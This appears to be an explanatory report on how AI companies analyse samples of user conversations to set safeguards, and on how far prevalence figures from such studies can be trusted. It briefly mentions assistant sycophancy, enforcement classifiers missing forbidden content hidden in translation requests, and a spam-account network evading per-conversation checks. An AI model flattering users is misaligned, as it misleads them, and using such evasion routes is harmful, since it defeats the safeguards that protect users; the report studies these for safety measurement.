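# How AI developers use studies of real user conversations to set safeguards, and how far those studies can be trusted

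## What developers learn from user conversations, and why they use it to set safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep records of people's conversations with their AI assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since late 2024, all three companies have analysed large samples of these records and published some of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used the results to set safeguards, such as how the assistant should answer someone who mentions suicide, or which accounts to ban.

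### Who holds the conversations

A conversation log is a stored record of a user's messages and the assistant's replies, in order, usually with details such as the date, language, country and an account identifier. Hardly anyone besides the company that runs the assistant holds these logs. Users can reread their own chats. Outside testers can learn a good deal about the model by sending it prompts and studying the replies, but this doesn't show them what other people ask it.

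Public collections of conversations exist, but they are unrepresentative. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, compared two of them with traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat held a large number of requests for prompts to feed to image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M held more conversations in which people tested the model's abilities and limits. Surveys also have problems, and Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, a Google study of image-making with Gemini, mention small samples, short questionnaires, faulty memory and, lately, chatbots among the respondents in survey panels.

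Developers have the best view of how people use their products, but in 2024 there was still very little public data on it. Tamkin and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give several reasons. People tell assistants private things about themselves and their employers. Having staff read the conversations also raises ethical concerns, because the work is repetitive and some of the material is distressing. Competitors would learn about a company's customers from published usage data. And users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Language models have since taken over most of the reading, which makes the volume manageable and spares staff the distressing work, but companies still have a commercial reason not to publish.

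### The basic terms

Suppose a company wants to know how often people ask its assistant whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Its analysts draw 100,000 conversations from production traffic, meaning real conversations from the live product rather than tests made up by staff or software. They then have to write down what counts, including whether to count a question about one missed dose or a nurse asking on behalf of a patient. The written list of categories and definitions is called a taxonomy. A classifier, which is an automated system and here usually a language model with written instructions, then assigns each conversation or message to a category.

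Prevalence is the share of conversations, messages or users in which something occurs. If the classifier puts 300 of the 100,000 conversations in the medicine category, the prevalence is 0.3% of conversations. Those 300 conversations might come from 280 of 40,000 users, or 0.7%, and contain 900 relevant messages out of a million, or 0.09%. These figures differ a lot but are all correct, so a percentage means very little without its unit.

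This exercise is a usage study, an analysis of a sample of real conversations between users and an AI assistant. If the company responds by training the model to suggest calling the prescribing doctor, that change is a safeguard, which is any measure meant to reduce harm from an assistant. Other safeguards include filters, account bans and messages that point users to a crisis line.

### What the companies have published

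Eight publications carry most of the evidence.

- December 2024: Tamkin and colleagues introduced Clio, a tool that groups Claude conversations by topic and shows analysts descriptions of the groups in place of the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights; it stays Clio here.
- March 2025: OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, give the full account, and the joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions alongside a four-week controlled trial.
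- June 2025: Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 conversations in which people brought Claude an emotional or personal need.
- September 2025: OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a working paper, "How People Use ChatGPT", by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It draws on 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans.
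- October 2025: OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or unhealthy attachment to the model, and reports on a model update meant to improve the replies.
- January 2026: Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a pattern they call disempowerment. Anthropic puts the sample at about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.
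- April 2026: Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a million conversations and asks what people want advice on, and how often Claude is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters them or agrees too readily.
- July 2026: Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, mapped what people do with Gemini at work and at home.

ATLAS is the largest of Google's efforts and the least related to safety. It covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, split about equally between the Gemini app, AI Mode (the conversational version of Google Search) and the Gemini API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. Google's software removed personal details, separated work use from other use, summarised each interaction and grouped similar summaries. It then matched the groups to official American lists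 of occupations, job tasks and daily activities. ATLAS found that more than 86% of conversational use happens outside work, and that in the median occupation with any AI use, people use it for only 21% of the job's tasks.

This project does not appear to have led to any safeguard. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), which announced it, presents it as evidence about the economy. Neither the announcement nor the full report's summary, methods and discussion connect a finding to a protective measure. The sample is also poorly suited to setting safeguards. Google left out prompts that got no reply, for instance because they broke its usage policies. This is ordinary data cleaning for economic research, but a safety team would want to see those prompts. Some of the findings could still help a safety team. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations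 took place outside office hours. Iscenko and colleagues read this as a gain in access, but it also means that many people are asking when a professional is hard to reach.

Almost every figure in these publications is self-reported, which here always means that a company reports it about its own product. Survey researchers use the term for the answers people give about themselves, and OpenAI uses it that way for the feelings of its trial participants. LeadDev, an outlet for software engineers, pointed out that ATLAS is self-reported and that nobody independent had audited it. A self-reported figure can be accurate, but the company that reports it also chose the question, wrote the definitions, ran the count and decided what to publish. There are few exceptions, one being a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data.

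### What real conversations add

A company can write safeguards without conversation logs. Staff can imagine how a product might hurt someone, ask specialists what a good reply would be, and test the model before release, often by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. A major advantage of this approach is that it can happen before any user is exposed to harm, whereas logs record a harm only after someone has encountered it.

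Tests of this kind have limited coverage because, as Tamkin and colleagues put it, they "can only test for issues we think to look for". The post that accompanied their paper, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), describes a case that a list of test prompts would have been very unlikely to catch. In late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using similarly built prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

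Anthropic has also used conversation logs to look for problems when its tests were most likely to be out of date. It ran a wide range of safety tests before launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, then used Clio to screen for harms the tests might have missed. In the months before the 2024 US election, it also used Clio to look for groups of conversations about voting and politics.

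Developers also find faults in existing safeguards this way. Anthropic compared Clio's ratings of which groups of conversations looked worrying with the output of its existing enforcement classifiers. The classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when the user had asked for a translation. They also flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs (because of the personal details), programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. False alarms like these get in the way of harmless users, but someone who tests a filter by thinking up harmful requests is unlikely to find them.

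Developers also use conversation logs to learn how often a problem occurs. For its October 2025 work, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers and advised on the approach. A psychiatrist can describe a good reply to a frightened and deluded person, but OpenAI needs the logs to find out how many such people write to ChatGPT in a given week. That number helps developers judge how much effort the problem deserves and how many other people a clumsy fix would bother.

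Counts are less reliable when the kind of conversation being counted is very rare. OpenAI warns that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide are so uncommon that small differences in method can change the reported figures significantly. It therefore also runs offline evaluations, which test the model outside the live product on prepared conversations chosen because the model is likely to fail on them. The failure rate on these tests is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Developers can use traffic to estimate roughly how common a problem is, and the prepared cases to measure more precisely whether a new model handles the hardest conversations better.

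Real conversations also show how problems develop, which is hard to imagine without examples. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic looked at how people push back when they dislike Claude's answer about a relationship, for example by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Its researchers then built artificial training conversations around those patterns. After the disempowerment study, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss behaviour that builds up over many of them. Sometimes the link between findings and safeguards is less direct. Anthropic says only that its June 2025 results inform its consultations and joint testing with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support.

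Chat logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may get a balanced answer and leave anyway, or may never have meant to leave. Because of this gap, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab paired their log analysis with a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. Most usage studies don't include a trial like this, so researchers have to infer harm from the text alone.

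### From sample to outside check

OpenAI describes its procedure in five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or the product, and keep measuring. Work with Clio can instead begin with the discovery of a group of conversations that nobody had thought to look for. To judge either kind of study, a reader also needs to know how the company drew its sample, what it published, and who could check it. The steps below are in rough order, though in practice companies circle back, and each comes with a question to ask.

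1. The company draws a sample from its production traffic. Which conversations had no chance of getting in?
2. A classifier sorts the sample. How often is it wrong, and does it mostly miss real cases or flag false ones?
3. Privacy measures remove or blur what could identify people. Could someone who knows a user still recognise them, and which findings did the blurring cost?
4. The company chooses which findings to act on. Why these, and who decided?
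5. It changes the model or the product and tests the change. Would the number have moved anyway?
6. It publishes. Would an embarrassing result have appeared too?
7. Outsiders check. Could they rerun the analysis on the same data, or repeat it on new data, or did they have only the company's account to go on?

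## Choosing which conversations to count

A prevalence figure is a fraction that depends heavily on choices a company makes before it runs any classifier. The company decides which products to include, which people to leave out, which dates to cover, and whether a person with fifty conversations counts once or fifty times. Each decision may be defensible, but together they can change the published figure severalfold, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

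### How Anthropic arrived at 2.9%

Anthropic published most of the steps in its June 2025 study of emotional support. It took about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai and looked for "affective" ones, meaning direct, personal exchanges with Claude that people begin out of an emotional or psychological need. Six kinds qualified: interpersonal advice, coaching, psychotherapy or counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. A conversation could belong to more than one.

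The analysts left out requests for content, such as stories, blog posts and fictional dialogue, because they considered these to be uses of Claude as a tool. They also left out roleplay in which the user had sent fewer than four messages. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of all conversations, and most of these were advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

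The 2.9% is a percentage of the full sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the sample size as 4,459,238 conversations, and the 131,484 affective conversations are 2.9% of that. The requests for content were therefore excluded from the affective count but included in the total. If they made up 30% of the sample (an invented figure), affective conversations would be 4.2% of the rest. Likewise, "less than 0.5%" of all conversations could be as much as a sixth of the affective ones.

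Anthropic also checked what its definition missed. It took 116,015 conversations that weren't requests for content and had Claude judge separately whether each was emotionally important to the user. Of the conversations Claude judged important, 86% fell into at least one of the six categories. The other 14% often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or the analysis of poems, which Anthropic had deliberately left out as information-seeking. A conversation in which someone frightened by a test result asks what it means could easily be missing from the 2.9%.

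### Products, people and dates

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists, used a random sample of messages that logged-in adults sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A classifier assigned each message one of 24 topics. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. Computer programming made up 4.2%, and "relationships and personal reflection" 1.9%.

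Both samples leave out business accounts, which raises the share of personal and emotional use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), from the data series that grew out of the paper, also excludes enterprise accounts, along with Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use because of these exclusions. Leaving out products can also hide a risk. For example, a sample of Claude.ai conversations would miss a companionship app that another company built on Claude, even if many lonely people used it. Methods sections usually list the plans sampled in their first lines, and it's worth comparing that list with everything the company sells.

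Exclusions of people and conversations are easier to miss. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, in a version covering data up to December 2025, lists four for Signals:

- users who opted out of having their messages used to train models
- users who gave an age under 18
- conversations that the user had deleted
- accounts that had been deactivated or banned

There are good reasons for all four exclusions, but they probably lower the result for most questions about safety. People may be more likely to delete a chat about an affair or an overdose than one about a recipe, and OpenAI bans accounts for the kind of use that a misuse study is meant to count. The effect of opt-outs is harder to predict. Some of these users are presumably protecting private troubles and others confidential work, so removing them could raise or lower the share of emotional conversations. Readers can judge how much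 the exclusions matter only if the company says how many conversations each one removed. Anthropic's appendix describes the 2025 sample in one sentence, which covers its size, the random draw, the plans and the dates but doesn't mention opt-outs, deletions or bans.

Leaving out minors limits what a study can be used for. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half the messages in the ChatGPT study, so teenagers just below the cut-off may well be heavy users too, but the results can't show what they need. The cut-off also lets some minors through, because it relies on the age that people give. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would start predicting which accounts probably belong to someone under 18. If its researchers filter on predicted age from now on, some results will shift for that reason alone. Anthropic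 describes its findings as adult usage because Claude.ai is only open to adults, but that rule can't guarantee that everyone who signed up is an adult.

The dates a sample covers matter because topic shares have to add up to 100%. Tutoring made up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages and follows the school year. When it falls in the summer, every other topic's share rises, including that of relationships, even if people discuss them no more than before. Anthropic's sample covers just 13 days, from 6 to 18 April 2025, so it can't show seasonal changes. A long window averages over real changes, such as the fall in writing from 34% to 24% of ChatGPT messages within about a year.

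A company's logging can also change during a long study. OpenAI weights the messages in Signals so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic, and reports that the effect is minor. A study that covers many months should mention a correction like this.

### One conversation per user, or all of them

If analysts draw conversations at random, someone with 200 conversations has 200 chances of getting into the sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a separate paper with the same main title), collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants had an average of 162 conversations, but the median was 60, and a quarter had 15 or fewer. The less active half therefore contributed at most 12% of all the conversations, so a random sample of them would mostly describe the more active half.

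Researchers can correct for this by giving each person equal weight. In the trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues worked out each participant's mix of topics and then averaged the mixes. Anthropic partly corrected for it in its 2026 study of personal guidance by filtering the million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. Heavy users were still more likely to be in the sample, but they no longer appeared in it many times.

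Counting every conversation, rather than one per person, can raise or lower a figure depending on who does the thing being counted. It raises the rate of companionship-seeking if that comes from a small group of very active users, and lowers the rate of crises if those come from many occasional users who each have one. If a study's methods section doesn't include "unique users", "deduplicated" or "averaged per user", the study probably counts every conversation from heavy users.

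In Anthropic's 2025 study, the sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in every affective category, and Anthropic concludes that a few heavy users aren't driving the results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sampling a small fraction of conversations produces a low number per user whether or not heavy users supply most of the traffic. For example, if 1 conversation in 100 is sampled, most users with 20 emotional conversations in the period won't appear at all, and those who do will appear 1.1 times on average. Interpreting the 1.15 requires knowing what fraction of all conversations Anthropic sampled, which the appendix's description of the data doesn't include. Anthropic does say that heavy users may exist and that it did no analysis at the level of users.

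### What the percentage is a percentage of

In a hypothetical week, an assistant's 1,000 users have 5,000 conversations and send 50,000 messages. The company wants to know how often people say they are lonely. Here are two ways the week might go.

| | Twenty people mention it briefly | Two people talk about it constantly |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say it | 20 | 2 |
| Conversations containing it | 20 | 20 |
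| Messages containing it | 40 | 200 |
| Share of weekly users | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of conversations | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of messages | 0.08% | 0.4% |

The share of conversations is 0.4% in both weeks, but in the week of brief mentions the share of users is ten times higher and the share of messages is five times lower. If a company published only the 0.4%, readers could not tell whether it reflected a common, passing remark or two people in serious difficulty.

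A longer time window can raise the share of users without changing the share of conversations. If a new group of 20 people mentions loneliness each week for four weeks, and the same 1,000 people use the assistant throughout, the share of users is 2% in any one week but 8% over the month. The share of conversations stays at 0.4%. Percentages of users therefore need a stated period and a definition of "active". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, for example, covers adults who were active in the seven days before the first of each month, so its figures will leave out many people who open ChatGPT only occasionally.

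The same table helps in interpreting OpenAI's October 2025 estimates on suicide. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentage for messages is a third of the percentage for users, even though its definition is broader. The two figures are compatible because people who are thinking about suicide also send ChatGPT many messages about other things, and one message is enough for a user to be counted in the 0.15%.

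In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that scale, 0.15% of users is about a million people and 0.05% of messages is 9 million. If those million people had sent all 9 million messages, they would have averaged eight or nine each. The real average must be lower, because the 9 million also include messages with implicit signs from people outside that group. These calculations are rough, because the volumes are a few months older than the percentage estimates.

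The phrase "share of messages" can be misleading. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers sampled conversations and then picked one message at random from each. Signals samples messages directly, and OpenAI notes that the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. If 99 conversations have two messages each and one conversation about a divorce has 100, the divorce makes up 34% of the messages but only 1% of a sample that takes one message from each conversation. So the paper's 1.9% is closer to a share of conversations than "share of messages" suggests.

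Sampling messages directly might give a higher figure if conversations about relationships run long, and there is a little evidence that they do. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of Australian conversations in the public WildChat collection, found an average of 2.96 turns for relationships and personal reflection, compared with 3.13 for tutoring and health and 2.57 for personal writing. Conversations are also an awkward unit because some people start a new chat for every question and others keep everything in one thread.

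Press coverage is a poor guide to units. OpenAI's announcement described the paper's sample as 1.5 million conversations. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, which carried a Washington Post article, described it as the chat logs of 1.5 million users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, has 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. (That is hard to square with one message per conversation, so the paper may combine more than one sample.)

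### Why 2.9%, 1.9% and 6% measure different things

Anthropic's 2.9% and the ChatGPT paper's 1.9% are close, but they don't measure the same thing. When Anthropic wrote that its result matched earlier OpenAI research, it meant the March 2025 work with the MIT Media Lab. The ChatGPT paper came out three months after Anthropic's study.

| | Anthropic, June 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
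|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 2.9% | 1.9% | about 6% |
| Share of | all sampled conversations | messages, one from each sampled conversation | conversations, filtered for unique users |
| Period | 13 days in April 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| What counts | personal exchanges driven by an emotional need | personal reflection, or advice on relationships and feelings | requests for advice about one's own life |
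| Labels | several allowed | one only | not comparable with the other two |

The examples OpenAI gave its classifier show how much the definitions differ. They put a request for ChatGPT to be an "AI girlfriend" under games and role play, a request for tips on reducing stress under health, and a message from a user who had a great day and asks how ChatGPT's was under chitchat. None of these counts toward the 1.9%. Anthropic's definition covers romantic roleplay and companionship, and might well cover the request for stress tips too. A question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary is in OpenAI's category but is less likely to fit Anthropic's. OpenAI also allows only one topic per message, whereas Anthropic counted a conversation if any of its six categories applied.

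The two companies' totals also cover different mixes of use. About 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, whereas Anthropic describes the vast majority of Claude use as work-related. Similar percentages would suggest that a larger share of personal conversations were emotional on Claude than on ChatGPT if the studies used the same definitions, but they don't, so the similarity isn't evidence of much. Both studies do support the claim that emotional conversations, on a fairly narrow definition, are a small part of what people do with these assistants.

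Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6% is about double the figure from a year earlier, but the two can't show whether emotional use of Claude grew. It may have, but Anthropic changed both the definition and the treatment of heavy users between the studies. The 6% counts conversations seeking guidance, and most of that guidance was not about feelings. According to the University of Michigan, 27% of it concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Guidance about relationships therefore made up about 0.7% of all conversations. Health and wellness made up 1.6%, whereas the 2025 study had deliberately left out requests for medical information. Career questions partly fit the 2025 definition, which counted professional growth as "coaching".

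### Why ratings and other companies' users don't fill the gaps

Most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Rated conversations are convenient to study because users have chosen to send them and have given their own verdict, but they can misrepresent how often answers are bad because users also choose when to rate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a bad answer, and users rate 10% of those and 1% of the rest. The company receives 1,090 rated conversations, of which 100, or 9%, contain a bad answer, compared with 1% of all conversations.

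The bias can also make harm look rarer than it is. Someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to rate the reply, and a user flattered by the assistant may be delighted with it. More ratings wouldn't help, because the same kinds of people would still be leaving them.

Rated conversations are more useful for finding examples of a problem or for checking labels. In 2025, Anthropic staff read 100 conversations from users who had opted in, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug, and compared their own labels with Claude's. This is a reasonable way to avoid reading private chats, but it covers only the kind of conversation people choose to send in, and the classifier may do better or worse on others.

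Another company's results are no substitute either. Chatterji and colleagues plausibly expect their data to come closer to the average chatbot user than earlier studies did, because ChatGPT has by far the most users, but an average can hide large differences between countries. OpenAI classed 11% of use as "expressing", where the user neither asks for information nor wants a task done. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that this had grown to roughly a fifth of conversations or more in each of their four countries. Part of the gap may exist because they labelled whole conversations and their data run to early 2026. Their participants were also people who do paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent the public in those countries any more than Claude's users do.

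A product affects who uses it and how. Anthropic attributes the very low rate of romantic and sexual roleplay partly to Claude's training, which discourages it, and warns that platforms built for companionship or therapy may see very different patterns. Someone who wants a romantic partner and finds that Claude won't take that role can go to another app, and will then be missing from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's sample was also text only, while OpenAI has found that emotional topics are more common in voice conversations.

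## Classifying conversations that no person reads

Anthropic's 2.9% and OpenAI's 1.9% are both based on labels that a language model assigned. Staff at the two companies read almost none of the conversations. The model's labeling method and error rate can therefore change a published figure as much as the choice of sample can, and more when the problem is rare.

### One conversation through Clio

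Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's main prompts and settings as they stood in 2024, so readers can follow an example conversation through the system. Suppose a woman called Dana tells Claude that her mother started taking blood pressure tablets last week and now feels dizzy. Dana names the tablets, the doctor and the town, and asks whether her mother can stop taking the tablets until an appointment on Thursday. Claude suggests phoning the doctor or a pharmacist first. Dana then asks for help with a text message to her brother, who she hopes will drive their mother to the appointment.

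Clio starts by applying a set of questions, called facets, to every conversation in the sample. Ordinary code answers the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku at the time) receives the transcript and a question, such as what the user's overall request was. The model must answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Dana, it might write that the user wants to know whether an older relative can pause blood pressure medication that causes dizziness, leaving out the text to her brother. Anthropic staff found that such omissions were the main fault in the summaries. In long conversations with several topics, the model sometimes left out some of the requests, though it typically kept the more harmful ones.

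Clio then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers per summary. These work like coordinates, so a computer can measure the distance between any two summaries. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. Dana's summary should be near one about a father who wants to come off his heart pills, even if the two share few words, and far from one about a broken spreadsheet.

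The next step, k-means clustering, sorts the summaries into groups. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can run into the thousands. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its summaries. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, however poorly it fits. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people who coordinate abuse could use them to work out how much traffic they can send before it forms its own group.

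A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for the cluster. The title might be "Advise on pausing or stopping prescribed medication". The model is given 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, so that the title reflects both what the summaries in the cluster have in common and how they differ from similar ones.

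Before analysts see the clusters, Clio discards those with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Anthropic skips both measures when its safety team is looking for misuse, because the team needs to trace it to accounts. Claude sorts the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down. Dana's conversation is now one of, say, 400 under a title about medication. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

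### Fixed categories

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers wrote the categories first, and a model then picked one for each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI has published the prompts for these classifiers and reuses them for Signals. In one, the model judges whether the user's last message is likely to be part of work and can answer only 1 or 0. In another, it chooses from the list of topics, which includes "other" and "unclear".

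Dana's label would depend on which of her messages OpenAI sampled. Her question about the tablets would probably count as health, and her request for a text to her brother as personal writing. Neither label would show that a patient might stop taking her medicine, because the list has no category for that.

Open-ended grouping is better for discovery because a cluster about medication can appear without anyone at Anthropic thinking of the topic in advance, as long as the topic is common enough. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove something is absent.

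Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a topic is. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a sample are about stopping a medicine. K-means might put 400 of them in Dana's cluster, 350 in one about side effects and 250 in one about caring for elderly parents. Using the size of Dana's cluster as the estimate would miss 600 of them, and changing k, the number of clusters, would change the estimate. A fixed-category classifier applies one definition to every conversation, and people can measure its error rate by labelling some of the same conversations themselves.

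Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026), which advises outside researchers on reading clusters, recommends using categorical classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to get a sense of what each category contains. Clio can do both, because a facet can also have a fixed list of answers, which Clio tallies. An analyst could find the medication cluster, write a definition from it, and run a classifier with that definition on a fresh sample.

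### How Anthropic tested Clio

Anthropic staff checked each step by hand. They read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by the company's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In the random half, 93% were accurate, but with only 100 conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations get both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

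To test the whole pipeline at once, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages, so that the correct topic of each was known. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did nearly as well in Georgian (93%) as in English (95%). The test was easier than real use because Clio, after forming the small clusters itself, had the correct list of 20 topics to sort them into. The conversations were probably also tidier than Dana's, since a model wrote them to fit a topic.

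Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of test conversations, which covered subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures. Tamkin and colleagues think that Claude's evasiveness explains part of the drop, because it affected both how Claude wrote the conversations and how it sorted them. Some of the topics also overlapped. In the hand checks, summaries of flagged conversations were slightly better than summaries of random ones, so the evidence is mixed. A better figure would be useful for the material that safety teams care about most.

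Staff and Claude also each rated how concerning the conversations were on a scale of 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Even with the same order, they could disagree about which conversations are concerning enough to flag. If Claude gave a 3 wherever staff gave a 2, and a 4 wherever they gave a 3, the order would match perfectly, but Claude would flag too many conversations.

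### How well models agree with people

Chatterji and colleagues didn't read ChatGPT users' messages, so they couldn't check their classifiers on them. They used 149 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, and compared the model's labels with those of human annotators. They reported the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

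kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 5% of conversations as distressed. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of conversations, mostly ones that neither marked. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A company that published only the 92% would make the label look reliable, even though the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance.

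The model's labels closely matched people's on whether a message was related to work (agreement of 0.83), but not on interaction quality, an estimate of how satisfied the user was (0.14). The annotators agreed with one another no better on interaction quality (0.13). They agreed only moderately on topic (0.46), the classification that produced the 1.9% figure for relationships and personal reflection.

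The blog The Thoughtful Technologist calls 149 conversations a tiny sample for checking the classification of millions of messages. The sample is too small to check rare categories. If relationships made up 1.9% of the test conversations, there would be about three examples, far too few to tell how often the classifier misses such conversations. The total number of messages matters little, because a random sample of 149 is about as informative for a billion messages as for ten thousand.

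WildChat may also differ from the traffic that the classifiers were meant for. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), whereas the ChatGPT study starts in May 2024. Researchers who can read their own logs can test a classifier on those instead, which is better. For *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of AI adoption at work, three annotators labelled 1,000 queries from the platform's own logs, and the model's agreement with the majority label was 0.82. By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reused OpenAI's prompts without any new check against human labels.

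Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did check similar classifiers on ChatGPT conversations from their four countries, about 50 from each. Kappa was 0.82 for sorting conversations into work, coursework and personal use. The "expressing" label was much less reliable. Its recall was 0.78, meaning that the classifier found 78% of the real cases, but its precision was only 0.35, so about two-thirds of the conversations given that label should have had another one.

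This changes how to read their finding that expressing makes up roughly a fifth of conversations. Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the missed cases. A flagged share of 20% becomes about 9%, which is close to OpenAI's 11%. The correction is rough because it relies on around 200 conversations, but it could remove the whole gap between the two studies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their figure as a noisy upper bound.

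It is harder to judge how a conversation went than what it was about. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested a classifier that labelled messages as collaborative or directive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used 300 WildChat conversations labelled by two people to test a classifier that detected whether the assistant had completed the user's task.

| Judgement | Agreement among people | Model with people |
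|---|---|---|
| Related to work (*When Less Is More*) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Collaborative or directive (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Task completed (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*) | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 |
| Interaction quality (Chatterji and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

When human annotators often disagree, a classifier's low score may reflect a vague question more than a bad classifier. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of which work activities people use AI for, pairs of annotators had agreement scores of only 0.41 to 0.58 when matching conversations to activities. Reading the disagreements can be more useful than the score. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that its classifier was mostly detecting whether a conversation contained a task concrete enough to complete, unlike a conversation consisting only of "Hi".

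Many of the labels that matter for safeguards, such as sycophancy or unhealthy attachment, seem closer to interaction quality than to work use. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A good kappa for topics is not evidence that a developer can reliably count cases of sycophancy or unhealthy attachment.

### Anthropic's cautions about clusters

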